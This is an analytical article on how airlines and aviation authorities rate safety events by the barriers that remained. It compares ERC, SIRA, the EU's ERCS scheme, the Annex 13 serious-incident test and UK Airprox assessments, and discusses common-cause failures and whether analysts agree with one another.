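Analysts can also easily count one barrier as two. When a passenger smokes in the lavatory, the smoking ban has failed, but the smoke detector and the extinguisher remain. The detector can't put out a fire, though, and the extinguisher is little use if nobody knows about the fire. If each works nine times in ten and the crew needs both, they work together only 81 times in 100. An analyst who treated them as two separate barriers would put the chance of failure at 1 in 100, when it is actually about 1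 in 5.

A barrier's robustness also depends on the circumstances of the flight. Nisula lists factors that change how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, including the condition of the aircraft, the weather, the length and state of the runway, and how tired the people involved are. A go-around (breaking off a landing and climbing away) is a strong barrier for a rested crew with plenty of fuel, but a weaker one for an exhausted crew with little left. The analyst should therefore rate the barrier as it was on that flight.

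The list of barriers shouldn't depend on one analyst's memory. According to ICAO, one limitation of ERC is that an organisation needs a barrier model, a description of the barriers its operation relies on, before it can use the method. An airline can take much of this from ARMS, whose examples mostly concern flying, but a maintenance company or an air traffic control provider has to work out its own barriers.

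Barriers that limit the loss cause a further problem because they can affect the answers to both ERC questions. When Nisula rated the fuel spill under the A310, he counted the exits, and possibly the jetty, as barriers, since passengers could have used them to escape. He also judged that the fire would have been a major accident rather than a catastrophic one. If he expected few deaths because people could get out, he counted the exits twice, once in the row and once in the column. He does not state in his slides whether he did. An analyst can avoid the problem by writing down which barriers she assumes would work when she picks the accident, and leaving those out of the second question.

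### Barrier or luck?

A barrier is a protection that somebody deliberately put in place, such as equipment an engineer installed, a procedure a manager wrote, or a skill an instructor taught, so the next crew will have it too. Anything else that helped on the day is luck. Skill counts as a barrier only if the airline trains or requires it, so a useful test is whether the airline would expect any of its crews to have done the same. It would expect every crew to follow a collision-avoidance warning, but it would not expect every crew to be able to land an aircraft with reversed controls.

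This test works for many cases, but not for the fuel spill. There, Nisula gave some weight to the aircraft's imminent departure, although departures aren't scheduled to protect against fire, so the timing was luck. But in the near-overrun, he gave no weight to the favourable conditions that kept the aircraft on the runway.

One possible explanation is that the aircraft in the near-overrun stopped at the very end of the runway, and nothing would have helped if it had needed a little more room. With the fuel spill, several unlikely things still had to happen before anyone got hurt. This suggests that the second question is about the whole remaining safety margin, a phrase Nisula uses. Barriers are the part of that margin that an analyst can most easily name and check.

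The matrix treats all luck alike, though, so an analyst who knows how narrowly two aircraft missed each other can't use that information in the score. Two aircraft that cross at the same height with no warning and no sighting may miss each other by several hundred metres or by ten. If no barrier was left, both events belong in the "not effective" column and score 2500, but the wider miss might have to happen hundreds of times before it produced a collision, and the closer one only a few times.

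### What one success shows

A poor barrier works some of the time, so a single success doesn't justify a high rating. A crew may get a warning, pull up and survive even if the warning system often fails.

Suppose an analyst knows that a warning system is either good, failing 1 time in 100, or poor, failing half the time, and thinks the two equally likely. The system then works once. A good system would do that 99 times in 100 and a poor one 50 times in 100, so the probability that the system is good rises from 50% to 99/(99 + 50), or about 66%. If it had failed instead, the probability would have dropped to about 2%.

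Analysts can therefore learn a lot about a barrier from one failure but little from one success. The stopping barrier is especially hard to judge because it worked by definition. If it had failed, another barrier would have been the stopping barrier, or there would have been an accident. An analyst who judges stopping barriers only by the events they stopped will never see one fail.

An analyst needs to know how often the barrier worked when it was needed, which she might learn from tests, simulator sessions or recorded flight data. She also needs a lot of cases, because showing with 95% confidence that a barrier fails less than once in 100 times would take 299 successes in a row. Few airlines will have that many for a rare emergency, so the rating usually rests on expert judgement.

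### How SIRA puts numbers on barriers

In SIRA, the companion method, analysts supply failure rates, whereas ERC has only verbal classes. ICAO left SIRA out of its 2024 guidance on ERC, but its 2026 overview covers both methods.

The analyst begins by defining the issue precisely, including the hazard, the aircraft types, the places and the period. She then works out how it could lead to an accident and picks the most critical scenario, or several. For each scenario she estimates four factors:

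1. **The frequency of the triggering event**, which starts the scenario. The choices run from virtually every flight to about once in 10 million flights.
2. **The effectiveness of the avoidance barriers**, which should stop the scenario before it reaches an undesirable operational state, such as two aircraft on a collision course.
3. **The effectiveness of the recovery barriers**, which should prevent the accident once the aircraft is in that state.
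4. **The severity of the accident**, in the same four classes as ERC.

Multiplying the first three gives the expected frequency of the accident:

accident frequency = frequency of the triggering event × probability that avoidance fails × probability that recovery fails

In one of Nisula's filled-in sheets, the triggering event happens once in 100,000 flights, and avoidance and recovery each fail one time in 10. The undesirable state then occurs once in a million flights and the accident once in 10 million. The tolerable rate depends on the accident's severity. This accident is a major one, and its rate equals the limit of one in 10 million that SIRA borrows from the certification rules. The tool puts it in the "secure" risk class.

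When rating an incident in which pilots found crossed controls while taxiing, an ERC analyst ignores the mechanics' test. If the airline then uses SIRA to assess the risk of crossed controls on future flights, the analyst has to include the test.

Nisula's main argument for SIRA is that other people can check it. Under the older practice, an analyst could conclude that a risk was "acceptable based on risk mitigation" without showing how effective the mitigation was. SIRA requires her to list the barriers and give each group a failure rate, which a colleague can dispute. The rates come from the event database where possible, and otherwise from estimates. Nisula concedes that some changes, such as a new management structure or outsourcing a service, may be impossible to assess this way.

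### The flight-controls example

Nisula's SIRA sheet for the crossed controls describes the barriers in detail. The triggering event is the maintenance error, the undesirable state is taking off with the controls crossed, and the accident is a loss of control just after lift-off.

The two avoidance barriers are the mechanics' test and the pilots' test. The mechanics may skip their test or do it carelessly, for example by checking that a control surface moves but not that it moves in the right direction. The sheet lists an estimate, labelled conservative, that they miss the error once in 100 times. The pilots' test gets the same estimate because it "may fail for the same reasons". ARMS multiplies the two figures to estimate that both tests miss the error once in 10,000 times.

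The recovery barrier is odd because ERC would count neither part of it as a barrier. According to the sheet, the crew can survive if the error affects only one pilot's controls and the other pilot is flying, or if the pilot who is flying manages to control the aircraft anyway. The sheet describes the first as luck. The second takes skill that few pilots could show, and it depends on the wind. ARMS's definition of the undesirable state, which ICAO reproduces, also excludes "providence" as a way out of it.

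Still, there is good reason to include luck in a forecast. If half of all such errors were harmless by chance, a forecast that left this out would predict twice as many accidents as it should. When analysts rate a single past event, leaving luck out shows how little the airline had in place to prevent an accident. SIRA would be clearer if it listed luck as a separate factor, since the airline can improve its barriers but not its luck.

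### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying one in 100 by one in 100 is correct only if the two tests fail independently. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. In the reliability engineering lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand calls two items positively dependent if the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. The probability that both fail is then higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities. Barriers that can fail together from a shared cause are dependent.

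ARMS's remark that the pilots' test "may fail for the same reasons" does not necessarily mean that the tests are dependent. A mechanic may be careless on Monday and a pilot on Tuesday without either lapse affecting the other. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. His typical coupling factors include shared procedures, staff, design and location.

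Several coupling factors could make both tests miss the same fault. Both checklists might ask whether the controls move but not whether they move the right way. The aircraft might be late, so that everyone hurries. The pilots might look less carefully because they assume the mechanics have already checked. An analyst who multiplies the two rates assumes that none of this happens.

In Nisula's scenario, the mechanic has crossed both the command channel and the monitoring channel of the controls. If he had crossed only the command channel, the monitoring channel could have revealed a mismatch. With both crossed, the two presumably agree and no fault appears, so the error has already got past one safeguard before either test begins.

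Engineers often describe dependence with the beta-factor model. It assumes two barriers that each fail with probability *p*, and it divides those failures into two kinds. A share *β* (beta) comes from a common cause that makes both barriers fail at once. The rest, 1 − *β*, strike each barrier separately. Both barriers fail if the common cause occurs or if each fails on its own, so

joint failure ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

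exida, a firm that certifies safety equipment, gives a formula with the same structure for a pair of devices of which only one has to work. It adds a squared term for the independent failures to a single term for the common cause. Its version uses failure rates over the time between tests, which brings in some extra constants.

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and the separate failures contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925, which is about eleven times one in 10,000. Nearly all of the total comes from the common cause.

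Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, supports the choice of 0.1 for *β*, writing that common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures. But this figure is for redundant equipment, and there is no strong reason to think it holds for two groups of people who follow checklists. The result depends heavily on *β*.

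| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Both tests miss the error | Compared with independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,050 | 2 times worse |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,694 | 6 times worse |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 11 times worse |
| 0.3 | 1 in 328 | 30 times worse |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times worse |

Even if only one failure in 100 has a common cause, the tests together miss twice as many errors as the multiplication predicts.

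Adding another barrier with the same weaknesses helps much less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. If a third test also misses one error in 100, multiplication gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three miss an error. With *β* = 0.1 and a common cause that defeats all three, the chance is about one in 999, hardly better than the one in 925 for two tests. Jones points out that no amount of redundancy can push the probability of failure below that of the common cause. He recommends making the components different from each other and keeping them apart, with no shared control, power or location. For the flight controls, the airline would gain more by making the pilots' test different from the mechanics' test than by adding a third test of the same kind.

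ARMS's figure may still be about right, since ARMS called one in 100 a conservative estimate. If each test really missed only one error in 1,000, the formula with *β* = 0.1 would give about one in 9,900, almost exactly ARMS's answer, so the caution in the individual estimates would make up for the missing dependence. An analyst who multiplied less cautious estimates would not have this protection. Suppose that mechanics cross the controls once in 100,000 flights, each test does miss one error in 100, and crews can practically never recover. If the tests are independent, the accident happens once in a billion flights, which just meets the limit for a catastrophic accident. With *β* = 0.1, it happens about eleven times as often as the limit allows.

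The beta-factor model is crude because it treats the two barriers as equally reliable and assumes that a common cause always defeats both. Rausand notes that a shared cause can disable only some of the items, and that analysts can model an important cause explicitly. In his example, two pressure sensors are connected to the same pipe. The analyst lists a blocked pipe and a calibration error as separate failures that each disable both sensors, alongside the random failure of each sensor. An analyst could treat the flight controls the same way and count a checklist that omits the direction of movement as a separate failure.

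Dependence between barriers matters for ERC too, even though ERC doesn't multiply failure rates. When the pilots find the crossed controls while taxiing, the analyst ignores the mechanics' test and rates the pilots' test. Alone, that test misses one error in 100. But the mechanics have already missed this error, and whatever misled them may also mislead the pilots. With *β* = 0.1, the probability that the pilots also miss it is 0.001081 / 0.01, or about one in nine. The margin is therefore much thinner than it looks in exactly the situation where an ERC analyst has to judge it. Safeguards on AI systems can also share weaknesses.

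When the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, judges how serious a deficiency at a power plant was, it considers whether the deficiency could have affected every redundant component in a system. If so, it adjusts the probability that they all fail from a common cause. In its experience, this often adds substantially to the risk. ERC has no such step, but an analyst can follow the same logic without a formula. She gives the failed barrier no credit as protection, but she asks why it failed. If the cause could also affect the barriers she is about to count, she should consider moving the event one column towards "not effective".

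## How do aviation authorities use remaining barriers in their own ratings?

Airlines in the European Union may rate their events by any method, but the aviation authorities there must all use the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). ERCS analysts answer the same two questions as ERC analysts, but take much of the answer from tables instead of relying on judgement.

### The law behind the scheme

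Regulation (EU) 376/2014 governs the reporting of events, which European law calls occurrences. Every report must include a safety risk classification. National authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) review the classification and share the reports through a central European database. Totals from that database would mean little if each authority rated events on its own scale.

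The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) set a common scale in law, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) laid down how authorities must use it. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2023, a date the Commission chose to give authorities time to prepare and to let EASA's annual safety review draw on a full year of uniform scores. Member states had to report on their use of the scheme by 31 March 2026 and must do so again every five years. The scheme also applies outside the Union, as EFTA's page on the act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034*, lists it as in force in the European Economic Area.

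Airlines and other organisations remain free to use other methods. DSAC's *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022), a handbook from the French civil aviation safety authority, lists the usual method as ERC for airlines and maintenance firms and the ordinary risk matrix for airports. An organisation sends its first rating within 72 hours of learning of the event and revises it as the analysis advances.

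If an airline has used the standard ERC matrix, the authority may convert the rating instead of starting again. Under the European Commission's procedure, the airline's column, which rates the remaining barriers ("effective", "limited" and so on), determines the ERCS score for closeness to an accident. Any mistake in the airline's judgement of the barriers therefore carries over. The authority does not use the airline's row, which rates severity, but works out severity afresh from the type of event and the aircraft's weight class.

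### Ten types of accident and five classes of death toll

The analyst first decides what type of accident the event would most likely have become. The European Commission lists ten types, which it calls key risk areas: airborne collision; aircraft upset (loss of control); collision on a runway; excursion (leaving the runway); fire, smoke and pressurisation; ground damage; collision with an obstacle in flight; collision with terrain; other injuries; and security.

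She then estimates how many people could have died, mainly from the size of the aircraft. An airliner that seats more than 100 passengers counts as more than 100 possible deaths, and so does any aircraft over a heavily populated area or a site such as a nuclear plant. The two answers together determine a letter.

| Severity score | Possible deaths | Value if the accident happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 1,000,000 |
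| S | 20 to 100 | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | None, only injuries or minor damage | 1,000 |

An event that could not have led to an accident gets the letter A and a value of zero.

Unlike ERC, the scheme therefore distinguishes small collisions from large ones, giving one that would have killed four people a tenth of the weight of one that would have killed four hundred.

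DSAC also points out that ERCS rates the worst accident, while ERC rates the most credible one. This mostly affects the death toll, because the ERCS analyst still picks the most likely type of accident. Nisula put the near-overrun in ERC's "major" row because he did not expect multiple deaths, whereas an ERCS analyst would count the 110 passengers and reach the top class for deaths. The Commission's table for excursions goes no higher than S, so the rating is presumably S.

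The tables can also exclude a mild outcome. ARMS considered two possible accidents for the kite on approach, a scratch and a crash. The Commission treats tethered objects as obstacles, and the lowest severity it allows for hitting an obstacle in flight is a single death, which rules out the scratch.

### Eight weighted barriers

Instead of ERC's four verbal classes, the European Commission uses a fixed list of eight weighted barriers, arranged in what it calls a logical sequence. The last column below, derived from the Commission's tables, gives the mildest possible rating for an incident in which that barrier stopped an airborne collision between large airliners.

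| Barrier | Weight | Mildest rating | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 | X9 | Green |
| 2. Tactical planning before the flight or other activity | 2 | X6 | Green |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | X5 | Green |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | X4 | Yellow |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on the warnings | 3 | X3 | Yellow |
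| 6. Late recovery | 1 | X1 | Red |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | X1 | Red |
| 8. Low energy (ground damage, excursions and injuries only) | 1 | Not applicable | |

The analyst identifies the stopping barrier and adds its weight to the weights of all later barriers on the list that remained. Earlier barriers don't count. She converts the sum, which ranges from 0 to 18, into a score from 0 to 9. A sum of 1 or 2 scores 1, a sum of 3 or 4 scores 2, and so on. If a warning system stopped a collision and both later barriers remained, the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which scores 3.

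Each barrier gets one of six labels: stopped, remaining known, remaining assumed, failed known, failed assumed, or not applicable. "Known" means the analyst has evidence of what the barrier did, and "assumed" means she lacks it. The distinction doesn't change the score, since a barrier assumed to have remained still adds its full weight, but it lets colleagues see how much of a rating depends on guesswork.

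The Commission doesn't tell analysts what to assume when a report leaves out whether a barrier was working. If a report of a near-collision doesn't mention whether the collision-avoidance systems were working, one analyst might label them "remaining assumed" and add three points, while another might label them "failed assumed" and add none. Three points move the score by one or two steps, and each step changes the value of the event tenfold.

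The fixed order is also a problem because real barriers don't always act in the same sequence. If a smoke detector lets the crew put out a lavatory fire, barrier 5 is the stopping barrier. The fire-resistant waste container belongs to design, barrier 1, so the analyst may not count it, although it could still have contained the fire if the crew had been slower.

In ERCS, the Commission counts luck as a barrier, listed as "providence" with a weight of 1, so a flight that only chance saved can score 1. A score of 0 means that the accident happened, so ERCS, unlike ERC, gives an accident ten times the value of a lucky escape. An analyst can therefore add up ERCS values without counting the two as equal.

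### What the weights assume about failure

The matrix combines the letter and the barrier score into a rating such as X3. The European Commission suggests optional colours, with red for X0 to X2, S0 to S2, M0, M1 and I0, yellow for X3, X4, S3, S4, M2, M3, I1, I2, E0 and E1, and green for everything else. Each rating also has a numerical value so that ratings can be added together. The value falls tenfold with each one-point increase in the barrier score, from 1,000,000 for X0 to 0.001 for X9.

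These numbers contain an assumption about how often barriers fail. Two points of weight make one step, and one step divides the value by ten. Apart from rounding, a barrier with weight *w* therefore divides the value by 10^(*w*/2):

| Weight | Divides the value by about | As if the barrier failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 time in 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 time in 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 time in 32 |
| 5 | 316 | 1 time in 316 |

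Adding weights amounts to multiplying these failure rates, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. The Commission does not claim that the weights are failure rates, and it doesn't explain in the regulation where they came from, but anyone who adds them up is treating them as failure rates. A crew too busy to act on a collision warning may well be too busy to see the other aircraft, and the scheme has no step that allows for this. An analyst who suspects a shared cause can at best label the later barrier "failed assumed".

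The implied failure rate for warnings, one in 32, looks too low. According to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*, Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, examined 1,184 collision-avoidance alerts over 12 months and found that only 38% of pilots followed the correct procedure. An incorrect response may still avoid a collision, and most encounters that set off an alert would have ended harmlessly anyway, but the two figures are still hard to reconcile.

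The steep scale does stop well-protected events, such as the cigarette end in the lavatory, from weighing as much as they do in ERC. An ERCS analyst could take the fire-resistant container as the barrier that prevented the fire, disregard planning as irrelevant and procedures as failed, and count the rest. The sum is 5 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 12, which gives a rating of X6, green and worth 1. The near-overrun, saved by favourable conditions, is S1, worth 50,000. An event that could have led to a catastrophic accident can therefore still be green if enough barriers remained.

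The drawback appears when an authority adds up a year of events. One X1 event weighs as much as 100,000 X6 events, so a national total may depend on a handful of cases. If the analyst rated one of them a step too high or too low, it may count for ten times too much or too little. In ERC, a one-step error changes an event's weight by a factor of five at most.

### The collision alert under both schemes

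ARMS gave the collision-avoidance alert among light aircraft a rating of 502, the value for a potential catastrophic accident with minimal remaining barriers. In ERCS the key risk area is airborne collision. Two light aircraft could hold between 2 and 19 people, so the severity is M. Barrier 5, the alert and the crew's response to it, stopped the sequence and adds 3 to the barrier score. Late recovery adds 1 if the crew might still have seen the other aircraft in time, and protections add 1 if chance might have kept the two apart. The total is between 3 and 5, so the rating is M2 (worth 1,000) or M3 (worth 100).

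The event is red in ERC and yellow in ERCS, because ERCS accounts for the small number of people involved. The same alert between two large airliners would be X2 (red) or X3 (yellow), depending on whether the analyst credited both of the weak barriers at the end of the list.

| Event | ERC | ERCS (plausible rating) | ERCS value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision alert, light aircraft | 502, red | M2 or M3, yellow | 1,000 or 100 |
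| Collision alert, large airliners | 502, red | X2, red, or X3, yellow | 10,000 or 1,000 |
| Microlight seen by luck from another small aircraft | 2500, red | M1, red | 10,000 |
| Near-overrun | 500, red | S1, red | 50,000 |
| Cigarette end in the lavatory | 50, yellow | X6, green | 1 |

ERC and ERCS use different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly, but their rankings can. ERC rates the microlight event well above the near-overrun, while ERCS rates the near-overrun higher because the airliner had 110 people on board. An airline that reports its ERC ratings to an authority may therefore disagree with the authority about which event was worse, even if they agree on every fact.

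### When an incident counts as serious

ICAO uses remaining barriers, which it calls defences, to decide which incidents a state should investigate. Annex 13, its rules on accident investigation, calls for states to investigate serious incidents involving aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg. A serious incident is defined as one with a high probability of an accident, and until recently investigators had to judge for themselves what counted as a high probability, with a list of examples to help them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) reports that some states used the list as a checklist, which it was never meant to be.

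The amended guidance contains a test that ICAO derived from ERC. *ARMS-Event Risk Classification* (Chakib, 2022) dates its application to 5 November 2020. The investigator asks whether the incident could credibly have become an accident, and whether the remaining defences were effective or limited.

| | Effective defences: several remained and would all have had to fail | Limited defences: few or none remained, or only luck prevented the accident |
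|---|---|---|
| **Accident credible** | Incident | Serious incident |
| **No accident credible** | Incident | Incident |

The investigator ignores defences that failed and considers "only those that worked and any subsequent defences still in place". The stopping barrier therefore explicitly counts, as it does in ARMS's own ratings.

In Annex 13, "limited" means that little or nothing was left to prevent an accident, which covers the "minimal" and "not effective" columns of the ERC matrix but not its "limited" column. An airline that rates an event "limited" in ERC is therefore not calling it a serious incident, and an investigator who treated the two terms as equivalent would open too many investigations.

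Severity matters much less here than in ERC or ERCS, since any credible accident is enough. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau gives the example of a small aircraft whose only engine fails. The credible accident is a forced landing, and the only defence left is whatever limits the damage. Over a town or mountains, that defence is limited and the incident is serious. Over an airfield, it is effective, although it is still the only one. A jet that loses one of its two engines in the cruise will probably divert, so no accident is credible and the incident is not serious.

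The Bureau and ARMS judge collision-avoidance alerts differently. The Bureau gives the example of two aircraft that lose their required separation. If both had collision-avoidance systems and both crews followed the instructions, the defences "were probably effective", and the event was an ordinary incident. ARMS rated the barriers in its own alert case "minimal". The cases are not identical, since the Bureau assumes working equipment and a correct response in both aircraft. But the main difference seems to be that ARMS rates the alert low because it is a last resort, while the Bureau gives credit for how well it worked.

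ARMS's reading is safer, at least on Eurocontrol's figures. A defence that pilots operate correctly in only 38% of cases should not count as effective just because this crew operated it correctly.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the test supplements the older list of examples and does not replace it. The AAIA, Hong Kong's accident investigation authority, reproduces the list, which includes near-collisions that required an avoiding manoeuvre, but adds that an item on it may not be a serious incident if effective defences remained. So the list suggests which incidents to look at, and the remaining defences determine whether they count as serious. This gives states some room to avoid investigating, because an investigator who wants to close a case can usually find a second defence. The Australian paper mentions a suggestion that states in general investigate too few serious incidents.

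### The UK Airprox Board

The UK Airprox Board assesses close encounters between aircraft, known as airproxes. Its *Airprox barrier assessment* explains that the Board publishes a barrier assessment for each one. The assessment covers nine barriers, some on the ground and some in the air, from procedures and controllers' awareness to warning systems and the pilots' own lookout. The Board colours each barrier according to how far it was available and how well people used it.

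Each barrier also has a weight, its share of a notional perfect defence. A group of experienced pilots and controllers chose the weights, and the Board stresses that they are subjective. The weights vary by airspace. Seeing and avoiding the other aircraft counts for 5% in controlled airspace, where controllers direct the traffic, and 20% in uncontrolled Class G airspace. ERCS gives each barrier the same weight in all airspace, so a pilot's lookout counts as much in busy airspace around an airport as over open country.

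The UK Airprox Board at one point described an "evolving Event Risk Classification (ERC) model" that would derive an overall grade from the barriers. Its recent documents don't show such a grade. The results in its *Assessment Summary Sheet for UKAB Meeting on 15th July 2026* (2026) list 15 encounters by risk category only: six in B, seven in C and two in E.

The UK Airprox Board says in *Contributory factors and risk ratings* that it assigns risk categories by what actually happened, not by what might have happened. Category A means a serious risk of collision, B that safety may have been compromised, and C that there was no risk of collision or that someone averted it. D is for cases with too little information. The UK added E for encounters that met the criteria for reporting but in which normal safety standards held. A single report contains both a barrier chart and a risk category, but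 no formula connects them.

The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025104* shows how this works. On 11 May 2025 an Embraer 190 airliner took off from Aberdeen as an H175 helicopter was returning to the airport from the south. The controller had cleared the helicopter to fly no higher than 2,000 feet and expected the airliner to climb above it in good time. An earlier take-off clearance had come too soon for the airliner's departure slot, and the helicopter came closer during the delay. The controller told neither pilot about the other aircraft.

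At one point both aircraft were at 2,000 feet and about five nautical miles apart. The airliner's crew noticed the helicopter, put off accelerating and asked the controller about it. The airliner was already 1,000 feet above the helicopter when they were still three and a half miles apart. At their closest, they were 2,200 feet apart vertically and 1.1 miles apart horizontally, and neither collision-avoidance system gave an alert. The airliner's pilot rated the risk of collision as high, and the helicopter's pilot rated it as none.

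The Board chose category E. It also judged one barrier, the pilots' awareness of the other aircraft, ineffective because the airliner's pilot did not know about the helicopter before seeing it. The two findings are compatible because the climb kept the aircraft apart without that barrier. But the category alone does not show the one thing the controller could have done better.

An ERC analyst would probably choose a mid-air collision with effective barriers, which scores 50 and is rated yellow. If she thought a collision virtually impossible, she would score it 1. In ERCS, she could count the controller's plan as the barrier that stopped the collision and leave out awareness because it failed. The remaining weights add up to 10 (2 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1), which gives a score of 5. That is green whether the airliner's size makes the severity X or S. For this incident, ERCS comes closer to the Board's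 view than ERC does.

### Rating by distance and time

Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, have their own well-known rating scale. ICAO's runway safety manual puts narrowly avoided collisions in category A. In category B, the distance shrinks and there is a significant potential for collision. Category C incursions leave ample time or distance to avoid a collision, and category D incursions have no immediate effect on safety. Annex 13 also lists category A incursions among likely serious incidents.

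Distance is easy to measure but can mislead, because it ignores speed. Two aircraft three nautical miles apart will meet in 12 seconds if they are closing head-on at 900 knots, but in six minutes if one is catching up with the other at 30 knots. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from the trade body for air traffic control providers, therefore proposes measuring time to conflict alongside the usual count of broken separation rules. It argues that modern computing can reveal the true risk of an encounter even between aircraft that kept to the rules.

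Time to conflict still measures only how near the accident was in space and time. Suppose a van driver takes a wrong turn in thick fog and crosses a runway while an airliner with 150 passengers is coming in to land. The controller can't see the van, and the airport has no ground radar. The driver leaves on the far side without ever knowing where he was, when the airliner is still two miles out, or about 50 seconds away at 140 knots.

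This is probably a C on the runway scale, because there was ample time to avoid a collision. But nobody knew there was anything to avoid, and if the van had stalled, the crew would have seen it too late or not at all. An ERC analyst would find no barrier left and rate the event 2500. An ERCS analyst would rate it X1, and an investigator applying the Annex 13 test would call it a serious incident.

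The barrier rating is the better guide to what the airport should do, because it shows that the airport had no way to detect the van. But it loses some information that the distance rating keeps, since a van that left two seconds before the airliner touched down would also score 2500 on the barrier rating.

Eurocontrol's Risk Analysis Tool (RAT) for air traffic control combines the two approaches. As DSAC describes it, the user scores how much separation the aircraft kept and how fast they were closing, then scores how well controllers and pilots controlled the situation. The second score uses a barrier model that runs from detecting the conflict to the pilot's response to a final warning. The user also estimates how likely a similar event is to happen again, which ARMS deliberately left out. The rating does not account for how many people could have died, so a near-miss between two gliders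 can rate as highly as one between two airliners.

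## Do the ratings agree between analysts, and do they warn of accidents?

If two analysts rate the same event with ERC and get very different numbers, neither number is much use. Nobody seems to have published a study testing whether analysts agree when they use ERC or ERCS, so the evidence comes from similar tasks.

### Do analysts agree?

In the closest study, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, 10 accident investigators at a large European airline assessed 12 real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate on each event's worst outcome, most credible outcome and level of risk.

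ERC's first question is very close to one of these judgements, on which professional accident investigators disagreed. But the study had a small sample and was about ordinary risk matrices, which multiply severity by likelihood. ERC analysts might agree better because they don't have to estimate how often similar events occur. They also choose only among accidents, whereas some of the investigators may have had harmless endings in mind.

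In a second exercise at the same airline, software weighted the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and only 4 of the pilots proved reliable enough to use as experts. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* advises organisations to stop confusing experience with expertise and to train staff in published methods of expert judgement. That is awkward for ERC, because airlines usually rely on experienced people to judge the barriers.

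Studies differ on whether analysts agree when they code the causes of incidents. These studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a list of categories for human error and the conditions behind it. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a test in military air traffic control in which neither the controllers nor the human factors specialists reached good agreement on the categories. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, found HFACS reliable, both between raters and when the same rater repeated the task.

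The difference may come from the set-up. Ergai and colleagues recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS training workshops and gave them 95 causal factors, five for each of the 19 categories. Their raters had therefore just been trained, and did not have to separate the causes themselves. Analysts in small organisations and ERC analysts both start with untidy reports, and ICAO only recommends training, so the less favourable result is probably the better guide.

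An airline could measure its own agreement cheaply by giving the same reports to several analysts who don't confer. Petuhovs (2025), in *Expert-Based Risk Assessment for Flight Safety Using Kendall's W and Pearson's Chi-Square*, proposes a suitable statistic for experts who rank hazards. Suppose *m* experts each rank *n* items. Add up the ranks that each item received, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Kendall's coefficient is then

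*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 0 if the experts' rankings give every item the same total rank, and 1 if the rankings are identical. Comparing *m*(*n* − 1)*W* with the chi-square distribution tests whether the agreement could be due to chance.

That test is easy to pass. With 10 raters and 12 events, a *W* of about 0.18 is significant at the usual 5% level, even though it means an average correlation of only about 0.09 between any two raters' rankings. A safety manager learns very little from hearing that her analysts' agreement is "statistically significant", and should ask for *W* itself.

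Any measure of agreement on ERC's colours also has to allow for chance, because most events are harmless and analysts will often agree on green by luck. If two analysts each rate 70% of events green, 25% yellow and 5% red, but assign the colours at random, they will still agree on 0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 56% of events. If they actually agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.55, which means they have achieved 55% of the possible improvement over chance.

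### Do disagreements cancel out?

ARMS argued that disagreement on ERC's two questions tends to cancel out. This makes sense, because the worse the accident an analyst imagines, the more barriers there usually are to prevent it.

Analysts could picture different outcomes of the fuel spill under the A310 and still all rate it yellow. One might expect a small fire that scorches the aircraft and find little to prevent it, which scores 20 (minor, minimal). Nisula expected serious injuries and found limited barriers, which scores 21. A third analyst might think of a fire that kills many people but judge the barriers against it effective, which scores 50. The scores are even closer on two other diagonals of the matrix, one containing 100, 101 and 102 and the other 500 and 502. Ratings along a diagonal are similar because most steps in both directions of the matrix are fivefold.

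But the disagreements cancel only if the analyst who picks the worse accident also credits more barriers. A cautious analyst may instead pick the worse accident and credit fewer barriers. She would rate the spill as catastrophic with minimal barriers, which scores 502, about 24 times Nisula's rating.

The logarithm of the index is approximately the sum of a severity term and a barrier term. If analysts' ratings have the same variance *σ*² on both terms, and the correlation between the terms is *ρ*, the variance of the sum is 2*σ*²(1 + *ρ*). With *ρ* = −1, the disagreements cancel completely. With *ρ* = 0, the variance of the sum is twice that of either term. With *ρ* = 0.5, as when some analysts are generally more cautious than others, it is three times as large. ARMS's claim therefore depends on *ρ*, which an airline could calculate from a few dozen events rated by several analysts.

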